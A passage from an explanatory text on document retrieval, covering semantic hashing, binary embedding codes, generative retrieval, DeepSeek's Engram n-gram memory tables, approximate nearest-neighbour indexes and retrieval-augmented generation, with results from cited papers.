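The twenty tables find most of the close texts and still exclude nearly all of the unrelated ones, but each table must store a pointer to every document. Hinton and Salakhutdinov suggested the same remedy for learned codes, using several networks trained on different documents.

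Random boundaries ignore where the documents lie, so they waste bits. In *Document Hashing with Mixture-Prior Generative Models*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) measured how many of the top 100 results had the query's topic. With 32-bit codes on Reuters news, random hashing scored 39%, stacked Boltzmann machines 62%, and their own learned codes 83%. On the 20 newsgroups, the Boltzmann machines scored about 5%, no better than chance. That is hard to reconcile with the 2007 results on the same collection, so the rerun may not have been fair. Longer codes weren't always better. One method's score fell from 43% at 32 bits to 5% at 128, which Dong and colleagues think may be due to overfitting.

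In He and colleagues' survey, the best score on the newsgroups is 67% for methods that learn from text alone and 88% for methods that also learn from topic labels. Some of that gap is expected because the test uses the same labels.

### Do documents need semantic hashing?

Krizhevsky and Hinton used 28-bit codes to search 1.6 million small images, but remarked that the method "may be unnecessary" for documents. Search engines already had the inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. A single word gives a lot of information about a document's subject, while a single pixel gives almost none about a picture.

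The counterargument is that matching words misses paraphrases. Salakhutdinov and Hinton noted that TF-IDF gives "Wolfowitz resigns" and "Gonzales quits" a similarity of zero. Recent results offer some support for each side. *HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026) compared 38 search methods on 551 small retrieval tasks, using a score out of 100 that is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. BM25, the standard formula for ranking by shared words, averaged 50, while the best embedding model averaged 65. But BM25 came first on both collections of long documents.

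Testing short codes against topic labels also makes them look better than they would be for answering questions. Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, compressed embeddings from a model that normally uses 114,688 bits per text. At about 11 bits, they kept 99.5% of the original score for sorting texts into categories but only 5.9% of the score for retrieval. Retrieval recovered to 52% at about 115 bits and 96% at about 1,150. A 20-bit address may be enough to show that a story is about energy markets, but finding the passage that answers a particular question usually takes far more detail.

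### Binary codes from embeddings

Today's encoders already place similar texts close together, so a program can make a binary code by keeping only the sign of each number in an embedding, a method called binary quantization. This shrinks a 1,024-number embedding from 4,096 bytes to 128. The code is still too long for direct lookup, so vector databases use it to speed up comparisons, often while following a graph of links between neighbouring vectors.

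*Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) illustrates the loss with a query whose first four numbers, 0.62, −0.41, 0.33 and 0.18, become 1011. Every other vector with the same signs gets the same code, and documents with identical codes can no longer be ranked by their closeness to the query.

Tateno measured the cost for 33 embedding models. Binary codes alone lowered the score by 6.5 points on average. Taking the top 100 results and ranking them again with the original embeddings reduced the loss to 0.9 points. The averages hide large differences between models:

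| Model | Original embeddings | Binary codes | Binary codes, then reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| jina-v5-small | 64.9 | 62.9 | 64.9 |
| bge-m3 | 59.8 | 55.4 | 59.6 |
| multilingual-E5-small | 53.6 | 17.8 | 38.8 |

Tateno attributes these differences to how the developers trained each model, as neither model size nor embedding length explains them. Reranking can't recover a document that the binary codes left out of the top 100. The collections held only about 10,000 documents each, so reranking may recover less in a larger database.

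Most of the errors occur when two documents are at nearly the same distance from the query. Xiao and Cao (2026), in *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?*, point out that a code reverses a comparison between two documents only if its error is larger than the margin, the gap between their true distances from the query. With two-bit codes for one set of text embeddings, comparisons with margins under a quarter of the typical error came out wrong 49% of the time, while none of the 309 comparisons with margins above five times the typical error did. Search is especially prone to these errors because its final choices are between documents that are all close to the query.

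Sign codes are a form of hyperplane hashing that uses the encoder's own axes as the boundaries. Rotating the vectors before taking their signs replaces these with arbitrary boundaries, which can work much better or much worse. For Xiao and Cao's text embeddings, one-bit codes gave the wrong answer in 8.9% of comparisons between the nearest neighbour and other close candidates, and rotation raised the error rate to 15.6%. For a set of image descriptors, rotation lowered the error rate from 100% to 14.8%.

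Training a model to produce short codes works better than compressing its output afterwards. *Discovering Binary Codes* used its codes to filter candidates before a slower ranking, and recent systems still do this. In *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (2026), a learned hash code selects the candidates, which are then ranked exactly using the full embeddings.

### Addresses that a model writes

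In generative retrieval, a language model reads a query and writes a document's address one token at a time. In *Octen-WebGR*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a system for 201 million web pages. Each page's address is two numbers from 0 to 65,535, or 32 bits in total. The first number identifies which of 65,536 clusters the page's embedding belongs to. The second comes from clustering the differences between each page's embedding and the centre of its cluster.

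With this procedure alone, 51.5% of the first 100 million pages would have shared an address with another page. The figure would have been about 2% if the pages had been spread evenly, but real documents cluster together. Xu and colleagues therefore moved pages to nearby free addresses until each had its own.

They tested the system on searches for one particular page, such as "nyt connections" for the New York Times puzzle. It put the right page first for 59.6% of the traffic, compared with 46.5% for embedding search with added click data. It did especially well on new phrasings of requests for popular pages, but embeddings did better on rarely visited pages. These searches suit the method because each has a single right answer, which can be learned from past clicks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?*, found that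 written addresses have theoretical advantages over embeddings but don't consistently perform better in practice.

New documents are a serious problem, because the model has to learn in training what each address means. *Computed, not Memorized* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by returning to something close to semantic hashing. An encoder computes a 120-bit code from the document itself, so a new document gets a usable address without retraining. The query gives each bit a positive or negative weight, and a document's score is calculated by adding the weights where its bits are 1 and subtracting them where its bits are 0.

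The test used about 109,000 documents, with 40% kept out of training. The table gives the share of questions for which the right document was in the top ten.

| Method | Documents in training | New documents |
|---|---|---|
| Older numeric addresses (NCI) | 87.4% | 0.6% |
| Lin and colleagues' 120-bit codes | 87.6% | 77.7% |
| BM25 | 69.1% | 69.7% |
| Embedding search (GTR) | 83.8% | 83.8% |

Each document's code takes up about 15 bytes, compared with 3 kilobytes for its embedding. Another form of the boundary problem occurs here, because the search works through a code piece by piece and may discard the right document early over a few mismatched bits. Lin and colleagues run the search eight times with the bits in different orders and combine the results, much as locality-sensitive hashing uses several tables.

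Both systems restrict the search to addresses that exist, so they can't make one up, as a language model can when it writes web addresses from memory. They can still return the wrong page. Octen-WebGR's first choice was wrong for about 40% of the traffic, and in about half of those cases the right page wasn't in its index.

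## What does a hashed memory inside a language model store?

Engram, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in January 2026, is a set of large tables inside a language model. At each token, the model hashes the last few tokens into an address, uses it to fetch vectors from the tables, and adds them to its own calculations. The hash is exact, like Git's, so the address carries no information about meaning. The rows hold numbers that were adjusted during training along with the rest of the model. Models that use such tables depend on them for much of their factual recall, but a row doesn't contain a readable fact or a link to a source.

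### From tokens to a vector

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the lookup, which has five steps.

1. A fixed list merges variants of the same token, such as "Apple" and "apple", into one canonical number. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. The program takes the last two canonical tokens and the last three. Such short sequences are called n-grams.
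3. Eight hash functions turn each n-gram into eight row numbers, one for each of eight tables. Every table has a prime number of rows.
4. The program joins the 16 fetched vectors end to end into one long vector, e.
5. A gate decides how much of e to let through.

A toy version with two small tables shows how the addresses behave. Suppose the row in table 1 is the remainder of 7 × first + 3 × second after division by 11, and the row in table 2 is the remainder of 5 × first + 2 × second after division by 13. Engram's real hash also multiplies, but it combines the results bit by bit instead of adding them. The token numbers are invented.

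| Last two tokens | Canonical numbers | Row in table 1 | Row in table 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the Great | 3, 8 | 1 | 5 |
| THE GREAT | 3, 8 | 1 | 5 |
| the Magnificent | 3, 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Milky Way | 4, 13 | 1 | 7 |

Capitalization doesn't affect which rows a phrase maps to, but a near-synonym maps to different rows. "Milky Way" and "the Great" share a row in table 1 but not in table 2. Engram uses several tables so that phrases that collide in one can be told apart in another.

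The gate is needed because the fetched vector depends only on two or three tokens. It may be wrong for the context, or distorted by a collision. The gate compares the vector with the model's hidden state h, the list of numbers that the model has built up for the current token from everything before it:

α = σ(h · k / √d), where k = W_K e

Here W_K is a learned matrix, d is the length of h, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The model first rescales h and k to a standard size. It then multiplies α by a second learned transformation of e and adds the result to h. The formula resembles an attention score but has no softmax, so the gate α can be near 0, which lets the model ignore the lookup.

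### Exact addresses and learned keys

In Engram, unlike in semantic hashing, two n-grams with the same meaning share nothing unless training happens to give their rows similar contents. Collisions are very common. The DeepSeek model discussed below has 99,092 canonical tokens, which allow about 9.8 billion two-token sequences, but each table has only about 16 million rows. Each row therefore serves about 600 possible sequences, though most of them never occur in real text. If the hash functions behave independently, the chance that two given sequences share all eight rows is below 1 in 10^57. Each phrase therefore has a practically unique combination of rows, but it shares individual rows with other phrases, so training on one phrase changes part of what others fetch.

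Unlike Venti, Engram can't check what it fetches against the address, because a row doesn't record which n-grams map to it. Engram still fetches a full set of vectors for a phrase that never occurred in training. Those vectors were all learned from other phrases, and only the gate can suppress them.

Earlier designs used learned keys instead. Guillaume Lample and colleagues proposed product-key memory in 2019, and researchers at Meta later built their memory layers on it. *Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how product-key memory replaces a feed-forward layer with a large store of keys and values and searches for the keys nearest to a query. The model computes the query from its hidden state and splits it into two halves for the search. Two sets of 1,000 half-keys can form a million keys, but the search needs only 2,000 comparisons to find the best halves. Two paraphrases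 can reach the same slot if the model gives them similar hidden states, so product-key memory is closer to semantic addressing than Engram is.

The disadvantage is that the program can't select slots until the model has computed the query. Engram's addresses depend only on the tokens, so the program can fetch the rows early from cheaper memory outside the graphics processor. Cheng, Tian and colleagues attached a 100-billion-parameter table this way, which slowed the model by at most 2.8%. In a DeepSeek model serving 128 texts at once, one step reads about 3,000 rows per layer, or 0.8 megabytes out of 100 gigabytes, according to *Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines* (2026).

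### Comparisons at equal size

Cheng, Tian and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, which has many feed-forward networks ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each token. To build the Engram model, they removed 17 of the 72 selectable experts and used the freed 5.7 billion parameters for Engram tables. Both models had 26.7 billion total parameters, used 3.8 billion per token and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

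| Test | Experts only | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about little-known subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 50.9 | 55.9 |

Engram improved reasoning more than recall of rare facts, which is surprising for a memory. Cheng, Tian and colleagues think this is because looking up common phrases frees the early layers for other work. Earlier research found that when a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales", its internal state at "Wales" represents the country in the first layers and Diana only at layer 6. With Engram, the states at layer 5 were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the model without it.

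Another experiment suggests that some of the benefit has little to do with stored facts. In *NGM*, Qu, Dong and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's existing embeddings of the last few tokens and fed the result back in through a similar gate, without adding a new table. Across six small models, the average score on ten tests rose by 1.0 to 1.7 points, but the PopQA score rose by at most 0.3.

Other teams have had less success with Engram itself. In *Memory Grafting*, plain Engram beat a mixture-of-experts model by 52.4 to 52.0 on average at 2.8 billion parameters, but lost by 45.0 to 45.6 at 0.92 billion. Vollmer (2026) trained two models with hashed n-gram tables in *Think Twice*, and both learned to keep their gates almost shut. Deleting the larger model's 1.77-billion-parameter table changed its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by less than 0.001. Vollmer suspects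 that earlier layers already did the same work and that collisions made the vectors too noisy. Another possible reason is that Vollmer's gate was computed from the hidden state alone, without the fetched vector, so it couldn't let in good lookups while blocking bad ones.

Two large models now use such tables. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, described in DeepSeek's 2026 report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, has 196 billion Engram parameters and 552 billion others, and its tables also cover four-token sequences. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, described in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), has 51 billion parameters in n-gram tables and 125 billion elsewhere. The Qwen team found that larger tables kept lowering the loss while accuracy on tests levelled off, so a lower loss is not good evidence that a table holds more usable facts.

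### What a model loses without its tables

Cheng, Tian and colleagues also switched Engram off after training and left the rest of the model unchanged. The model kept 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt.

This shows where the trained model stores its facts, but not that the tables let it store more of them. Without its tables, the model kept 29% of its TriviaQA score, or about 15 points, while the comparison model, which was trained without tables, scored 48.8. A model trained without Engram evidently stores most of the same facts elsewhere.

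The released models show a similar pattern, with one exception. In *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) set every lookup to zero in three models. The table shows scores before and after.

| Model | PopQA | Belebele (reading) | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 44.2 → 20.9 | 93.9 → 89.1 | 96.4 → 95.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36.3 → 26.6 | 93.9 → 91.9 | 87.6 → 83.0 |
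| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 26.6 → 11.8 | 85.7 → 25.9 | 90.8 → 13.0 |

Storing n-grams in a table doesn't automatically separate knowledge from reasoning. LongCat can hardly do anything without its tables. It adds the fetched vectors directly, without a gate, so the rest of the model probably came to depend on them for processing ordinary text as well as for facts.

In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and measured a larger drop on PopQA, 36.8 points. Their starting score was also higher, at 52.4, so the two tests must have been set up differently.

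### Rare names and collisions

The DeepSeek tables take up 203 gigabytes, and two groups tried to shrink them by storing each number with fewer bits. Han and colleagues reduced them to 51 gigabytes with two bits per number, and the PopQA score fell only from 44.2 to 43.7. At about one bit, Chen and colleagues measured a loss of 3.9 points overall, 6.2 for the least popular quarter of subjects and 1.5 for the most popular.

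Chen and colleagues traced this to the gate. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate is 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". They then estimated how much an error in each row would change the layer's output. In one set of tables, rows that had come up more than 1,000 times in a sample of text served 32% of the lookups but accounted for under 4% of the estimated change. Rows that had never come up in the sample served 14% of the lookups and accounted for 23% of the change, so the tables matter most for rare names.

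The one controlled study of collisions is Lin (2026), *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory*. Lin gave each of the 100,000 most frequent two-token sequences and the 100,000 most frequent three-token sequences its own row and left the rest to share, keeping the total number of parameters the same. The loss was 4.480 with the private rows and 4.481 without them, a difference much smaller than the variation between training runs. Lin suggests that collisions may even help, because sharing rows discourages a model from memorising quirks of individual phrases.

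The study used a small model and only about 82 million training tokens, and it removed collisions only for frequent phrases. These phrases had larger gates than rare ones in Lin's model, but the reverse is true in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Both versions of Lin's model still had collisions between rare names, which could mix up two obscure authors.

### Inspecting, editing and citing a row

The gate shows when the model uses its memory. Cheng, Tian and colleagues plotted it over sample sentences and found that it opened at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way". However, the model has eight gates per token, and they showed only those that best matched meaningful phrases. The contents of the memory's rows are much harder to read. Han and colleagues found that the numbers in a row look nearly like random noise, although frequently used rows share some structure.

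Editing works better. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changed 2,000 facts in LongCat-Flash-Lite by altering only its tables. A simple version retrains the rows that the original question fetches at the last token of the subject's name. The model then gave the new answer to 99% of the original questions but only 59% of paraphrases, because different words before the name fetch different rows.

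Their full method starts by having the model write several phrasings of each fact. It then finds a change to the fetched vector that produces the new answer for all of them, and divides that change among the rows involved. Rows that many other texts use get a higher penalty for changing. Take a single number that has to rise by 6, with one rare row (penalty 0.1) and one common row (penalty 1). The method chooses the changes u₁ and u₂ that minimise

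(u₁ + u₂ − 6)² + 0.1u₁² + u₂²

The answer is 5 for the rare row and 0.5 for the common one. This gets most of the way to 6 and has little effect on other texts. With the full method, success on paraphrases rose to 97%, while the score on unrelated facts fell from 86.8 to 85.2. About 2% of the paraphrases still reached none of the rows changed for their fact, and these made up half of the remaining failures.

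The evidence so far comes only from LongCat, which has no gate and relies on its tables for nearly everything. Even in LongCat, someone editing the tables has to anticipate how people will phrase a question, whereas correcting a passage in a document store only requires changing the text.

A model can't cite a source from the rows alone. Training shapes each row through many small adjustments from many documents, often for several unrelated phrases, and the row doesn't record which documents contributed. Engram's contents are parametric knowledge, even though they have addresses and can sit in separate memory. An answer that depends on them has no source grounding unless a separate system finds a text that supports it.

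The accuracy scores above don't show whether the tables make a model hallucinate less, because an invented author and an "I don't know" get the same score. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who report that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without its tables still gives well-formed answers, but with wrong facts. It correctly names Anthony Burgess as the author of *The Pianoplayers* with the full tables, but names Ellen Gilchrist when the tables are compressed.

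The gate gives little protection against this kind of error. Chen and colleagues found that gates computed from the one-bit tables correlated at 0.989 or better with the originals, so the gate opens almost as wide for a damaged vector as for an intact one. It can filter out lookups that don't fit the context, but the wrong author's name fits a question about a novel as well as the right one.

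## How do vector databases and retrieval-augmented generation work?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives passages along with a question, usually from a vector database. The database stores an embedding of each passage, usually alongside its text, and is searched for the embeddings closest to the question's. To save time, the search compares the question's embedding with only a small share of the stored ones, so it can miss some of the closest ones.

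### One question from store to answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced RAG under that name. One of its tests used questions like "Who is the President of Peru?" with a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, when the answer was Martín Vizcarra. In a RAG system, the first three steps happen before anyone asks a question.

1. A program splits every article into passages. Lewis and colleagues used passages of 100 words, which gave them 21 million.
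2. An encoder turns each passage into an embedding.
3. The database builds an index, a structure that lets a search skip most of the embeddings.
4. When the question arrives, a second encoder turns it into an embedding too, and the database returns the passages with the highest dot products.
5. A reranker may reorder the results. This is a slower model that reads the question together with each passage, so it can only handle a shortlist of perhaps 100.
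6. A program puts the question and the best few passages into a prompt.
7. The language model writes the answer.

Lewis and colleagues did without a reranker and gave the model one passage at a time.

### Facts that splitting separates

Splitting can separate a statement from the words that identify its subject or date. Suppose the article on Vizcarra includes the sentence "He took office in March 2018, after his predecessor resigned." If a passage starts there, it may contain neither his name nor the word "Peru", and its embedding will then resemble those of passages about many other leaders. Another passage might include the sentence "The president has appointed a new cabinet," while the date and the name of the previous president, Pedro Pablo Kuczynski, are in the passage before it. Even if the search finds this passage, the model can't tell which president appointed the cabinet.

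Longer passages break fewer of these links, but they cover more subjects, so their embeddings are less specific, as *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) points out. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes a compromise in which the system searches short passages but gives the model a passage twice as long that contains the match.

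Another remedy is to put the article's title in front of every passage, so that the encoder's input includes "Martín Vizcarra". *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds the title to the question instead, which is only possible if the relevant article has already been identified. It also checks whether the correct answer stays whole when the text is split into passages of 80 to 140 tokens, because no search can recover an answer divided between two passages.

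In *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, Bennani (2026) compared ways of splitting documents into passages, using Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and an 8-billion-parameter model to write the answers. Letting neighbouring passages overlap, a common precaution, brought no measurable benefit and made the index take more resources. Splitting at the ends of sentences worked as well as splitting where the meaning changes, up to about 5,000 tokens of retrieved text, and took less computation. Answers got worse once the prompt contained more than about 2,500 tokens of retrieved text, though a larger model might be able to use more.

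A passage size that works well with five passages may also be a poor choice with twenty. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stack*, found that adding passages to the prompt always slowed the system down, but whether it made the answers better or worse depended on passage size and on whether the system compressed the text.

### Three ways to avoid comparing everything

A store of ten million embeddings with 1,024 numbers each holds about 10 billion numbers. An exact search multiplies every one of them by a number from the question's embedding. The numbers also have to fit in memory:

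| Format | Bytes per embedding | Ten million embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits per number | 4,096 | 41 GB |
| 8 bits per number | 1,024 | 10 GB |
| 1 bit per number (binary codes) | 128 | 1.3 GB |
| Product quantization with 64 pieces | 64 | 0.64 GB |

Approximate nearest-neighbour search reduces the number of comparisons, the computation each one takes, or both. The most widely used index is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which Dimitropoulos (2026), in *ANN Search*, lists as the default in the vector databases Pinecone and Milvus. HNSW links each embedding to some of its near neighbours in a layered graph. The bottom layer contains every embedding, and each layer above it contains a smaller random subset, with longer links. A search starts in the top layer, moves repeatedly to the neighbour closest to the question, and drops down a layer when no neighbour is closer than the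 current embedding. The long links quickly bring the search near the right region, and the short ones refine the result.

This method can get stuck. Suppose the search has reached a passage at distance 4 from the question, and its neighbours are at distances 5 and 6. A search that only moves closer stops here, even if the passage at distance 5 links to one at distance 1. To avoid this, HNSW keeps a list of the best candidates so far and follows their links too. If the list holds two candidates, it includes the passage at distance 5, so the search follows that passage's link and finds the one at distance 1. A longer list makes the search less likely to get stuck but takes more time.

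A cluster-based index, often called IVF (inverted file), instead groups the embeddings into clusters and stores the centre of each. A search compares the question with all the centres, then reads only the nearest clusters. With ten million embeddings in 10,000 equal clusters, reading ten clusters takes 10,000 comparisons with centres and another 10,000 with embeddings, or 20,000 instead of ten million. The search misses any close neighbour that lies just across a boundary, in a cluster it doesn't read. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robustness*, measured this on ten million image embeddings. Reading one cluster out of 10,000 returned at least three of the ten nearest neighbours for 46% of queries, and reading eight did so for 91%.

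Product quantization shrinks embeddings, and designers often combine it with clusters. It cuts each embedding into pieces and replaces each piece with the number of the most similar entry in that position's codebook, a table of typical pieces. For example, an embedding of 1,024 numbers can be cut into 64 pieces of 16 numbers each. If each codebook has 256 entries, one byte identifies an entry, so the whole embedding takes 64 bytes. For each question, the program cuts the question's embedding the same way and computes the distance from each piece to every entry in the matching codebook, which takes 64 × 256 = 16,384 short calculations. It can then estimate the distance to any passage by looking up 64 of these results and adding them.

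The loss comes from rounding. If a codebook for two-number pieces contains (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9), the pieces (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) are both rounded to (0.8, 0.2), and the difference between them is lost. As with binary codes, passages at similar distances can then swap places in the ranking, and reranking with the original embeddings can correct the order only among passages that are already on the shortlist.

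An operator can change how many clusters to read or how many candidates to keep for each query. But changing the total number of clusters or the number of links in the graph requires rebuilding the index, as *Analyzing and Reducing Search Quality Differences in Vector Similarity Search* (2026) explains.

### Does a missed neighbour change the answer?

Neighbour recall is the share of the k nearest embeddings that an approximate search returns. Papers on indexes usually also call this recall@k, although a near neighbour isn't necessarily a relevant document.

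Dimitropoulos tested how much neighbour recall matters for RAG by replacing up to six of the ten nearest passages with the next-nearest ones. Neighbour recall fell from 1.0 to 0.4, but the scores of the RAG answers hardly changed. On three sets of questions with human-written answers, a language model's grades for the RAG answers varied by less than 1%. One measure of their similarity to the human answers varied by at most 1.2%, and a noisier one by up to 5.1%. The replacement passages were nearly as close to the question as the originals, so they probably contained much of the same information.

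If so, operators may be using extra computation for precision they don't need. Dimitropoulos tested HNSW on six collections. Finding 95% of the 100 nearest neighbours took, on average, nine times as many distance calculations as finding 100 items that were on average about 5% farther away than those neighbours.

However, an index with high average recall can still miss every nearest neighbour for some queries. Wang and colleagues compared two indexes on 8.8 million web passages, both set to an average neighbour recall of 0.9. DiskANN, which uses a graph, returned all ten nearest neighbours for 77% of queries but none of them for 4.8%. ScaNN, which uses clusters and compressed embeddings, returned none for about 0.9%. A language model answered 74.0% of questions correctly with passages from DiskANN, 75.8% with passages from ScaNN and 76.7% with passages from exact search. DiskANN needed a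 neighbour recall of 0.96 to match ScaNN at 0.90.

The difference comes from how each kind of index fails. When a graph search gets stuck, it can be in the wrong region. In Wang and colleagues' worst HNSW searches on the image data, 41% of the results weren't among the 100 nearest neighbours, compared with under 2% for equally poor searches with clusters. Dimitropoulos substituted next-nearest passages, which resemble the failures of a cluster index, so his result is little evidence of what happens when a graph search ends in the wrong region. His collections were also small, with at most 79,000 passages.

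Missing some of the nearest passages also did little harm in Wang and colleagues' test. When the search returned four of the ten nearest passages, accuracy was still more than 91% of that achieved with exact search. It fell to 70% with two of the ten and to 40% with one. So for RAG, the share of questions for which the search finds almost none of the nearest passages is a better guide to accuracy than average recall.

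Compressing vectors can reduce retrieval quality more than approximate search does. In *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025), HNSW, an approximate search method, matched exact search for the top 10 and top 20 results and cut search time by about 26%. Storing each number in 8 bits with the same fast settings lowered retrieval quality by about 8% to 18% and saved almost no further time.

### From several passages to one answer

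Lewis and colleagues had the model read each passage separately and then combined the results. The probability of an answer y to a question x is

p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the k retrieved passages z. The first factor is the passage's weight, a softmax of its dot product with the question. The second is the probability that the model gives the answer after reading that passage. With three passages and invented numbers, the probability of "Martín Vizcarra" works out as follows:

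| Passage | Weight | Probability of "Vizcarra" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vizcarra's inauguration | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| The 2016 election | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| The presidential palace | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.52 |

Training adjusts the system to make correct answers more probable. This raises the weight of passages that lead to the right answer, so nobody has to label relevant passages at this stage. Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the language model together but kept the passage encoder fixed, because changing it would have meant recomputing 21 million embeddings.

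A second version takes the sum separately for each token, so one answer can draw on several passages. When this version wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, the passage that mentioned *A Farewell to Arms* had a high weight as the model began that title, and a different passage had a high weight as it began *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first token of each title, the weights evened out, apparently because the model could finish the title from knowledge stored in its parameters.

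The RAG system, using a language model with 400 million parameters, answered 44.5% of Natural Questions correctly. A model with 11 billion parameters and no retrieval scored 34.5%. Even when no retrieved passage contained the answer, the RAG system got 11.8% right.

Current systems usually put all the passages into one prompt and generate a single answer, so there is no sum over passages. This allows the model to compare passages, for example to determine that one president took office after another. But the search score now determines only which passages go into the prompt and in what order, not how much influence each one has. Developers also often combine an encoder and a language model that weren't trained together.

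Many systems add lexical retrieval. *EncouRAGe* (Strich, Scharfenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared nine methods on about 25,000 questions, and combining BM25 with embeddings worked best on all four datasets. Reranking improved results only marginally and slowed the answers. No retrieval method did as well as giving the model the correct document directly.

Agentic RAG lets the language model control the search. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe it as a loop in which the model chooses whether to search, reason, use another tool or stop. If the first search about Peru returned only passages on the 2016 election, the model could search again for "Peru president resigned 2018". Zhang and colleagues found that an agentic system could be faster than a fixed sequence of steps, though its answers were slightly worse.

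### Retrieval inside the prediction step

Two earlier designs tied retrieval more closely to the prediction of each word. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the nearest-neighbour language model (kNN-LM), which stores one entry for every token of a text collection. The key is the model's internal vector for the text before that token, and the value is the token itself. To predict the next token, the program finds the stored contexts closest to the current one and checks which tokens followed them. "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" should have similar vectors, since the same titles can follow both.

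A softmax over negative squared distances turns the neighbours into probabilities, much as in the associative memories described earlier, and the program mixes these with the model's own:

p(y | x) = λ · p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y | x)

If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.10 and the neighbours give it 0.80, then with λ = 0.25 the result is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.275.

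Khandelwal and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Adding the store lowered it from 18.65 to 16.12 on Wikipedia text, even though the store contained only text the model had already trained on. A model trained on 100 million tokens and given a store of 3 billion reached 13.73, while the same kind of model trained on all 3 billion reached 15.17. They also compressed each key from 1,024 numbers to 64 bytes. Computing distances from the compressed keys instead of the full ones raised perplexity slightly on validation text, from 16.06 to 16.5.

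Later work found that better prediction didn't always mean better use of knowledge. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55% of the gain without retrieval by combining two of the model's own internal representations. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) found that kNN-LMs did well on tasks that mostly need memory but failed at combining several facts, even with perfect retrieval. The title of *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) states another negative result. Khandelwal and colleagues had thought the method helped most with rare names and facts, but *kNNProxy* (2026) cites later evidence that the gains are mostly on common tokens. The store is also large and slow to search, so *MLP Memory* (2025) replaces it with a small network trained to imitate its output.

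RETRO, which Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) described in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, searches a store of text once every 64 tokens. It embeds the latest 64-token chunk, finds similar chunks in the store, and fetches each one along with the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document. Extra attention layers let the model use this text when predicting the next chunk. Both the matching chunks and their continuations improved the predictions. With a store of 2 trillion tokens, RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 on a large collection of test texts, with 25 times fewer parameters.

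Much of this gain seems to come from copying. In *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023), Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues traced most of it to tokens that appeared in both the store and the test text. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) replaced RETRO's embedding search with BM25 and prediction improved further, as one would expect if shared wording matters more than shared meaning. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) found some benefit beyond prediction. It reproduced RETRO with up to 9.5 billion parameters, and the model produced much less repetitive text than a comparable model without retrieval and was moderately more accurate about facts.

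RETRO needs extra layers and training, and kNN-LM needs access to a model's internal vectors. Putting passages in the prompt requires none of these, so it works with any language model.

### A failure budget

A failure budget gives each step its own chance of success, which extends the earlier calculation of how small failure rates compound. The figures here are invented.

| Step | Chance of success | All steps so far |
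|---|---|---|
| Splitting keeps the fact and its subject in one passage | 0.95 | 95% |
| The index puts that passage on a shortlist of 100 | 0.95 | 90% |
| Reranking keeps it in the top ten | 0.85 | 77% |
| The model reads it correctly | 0.90 | 69% |

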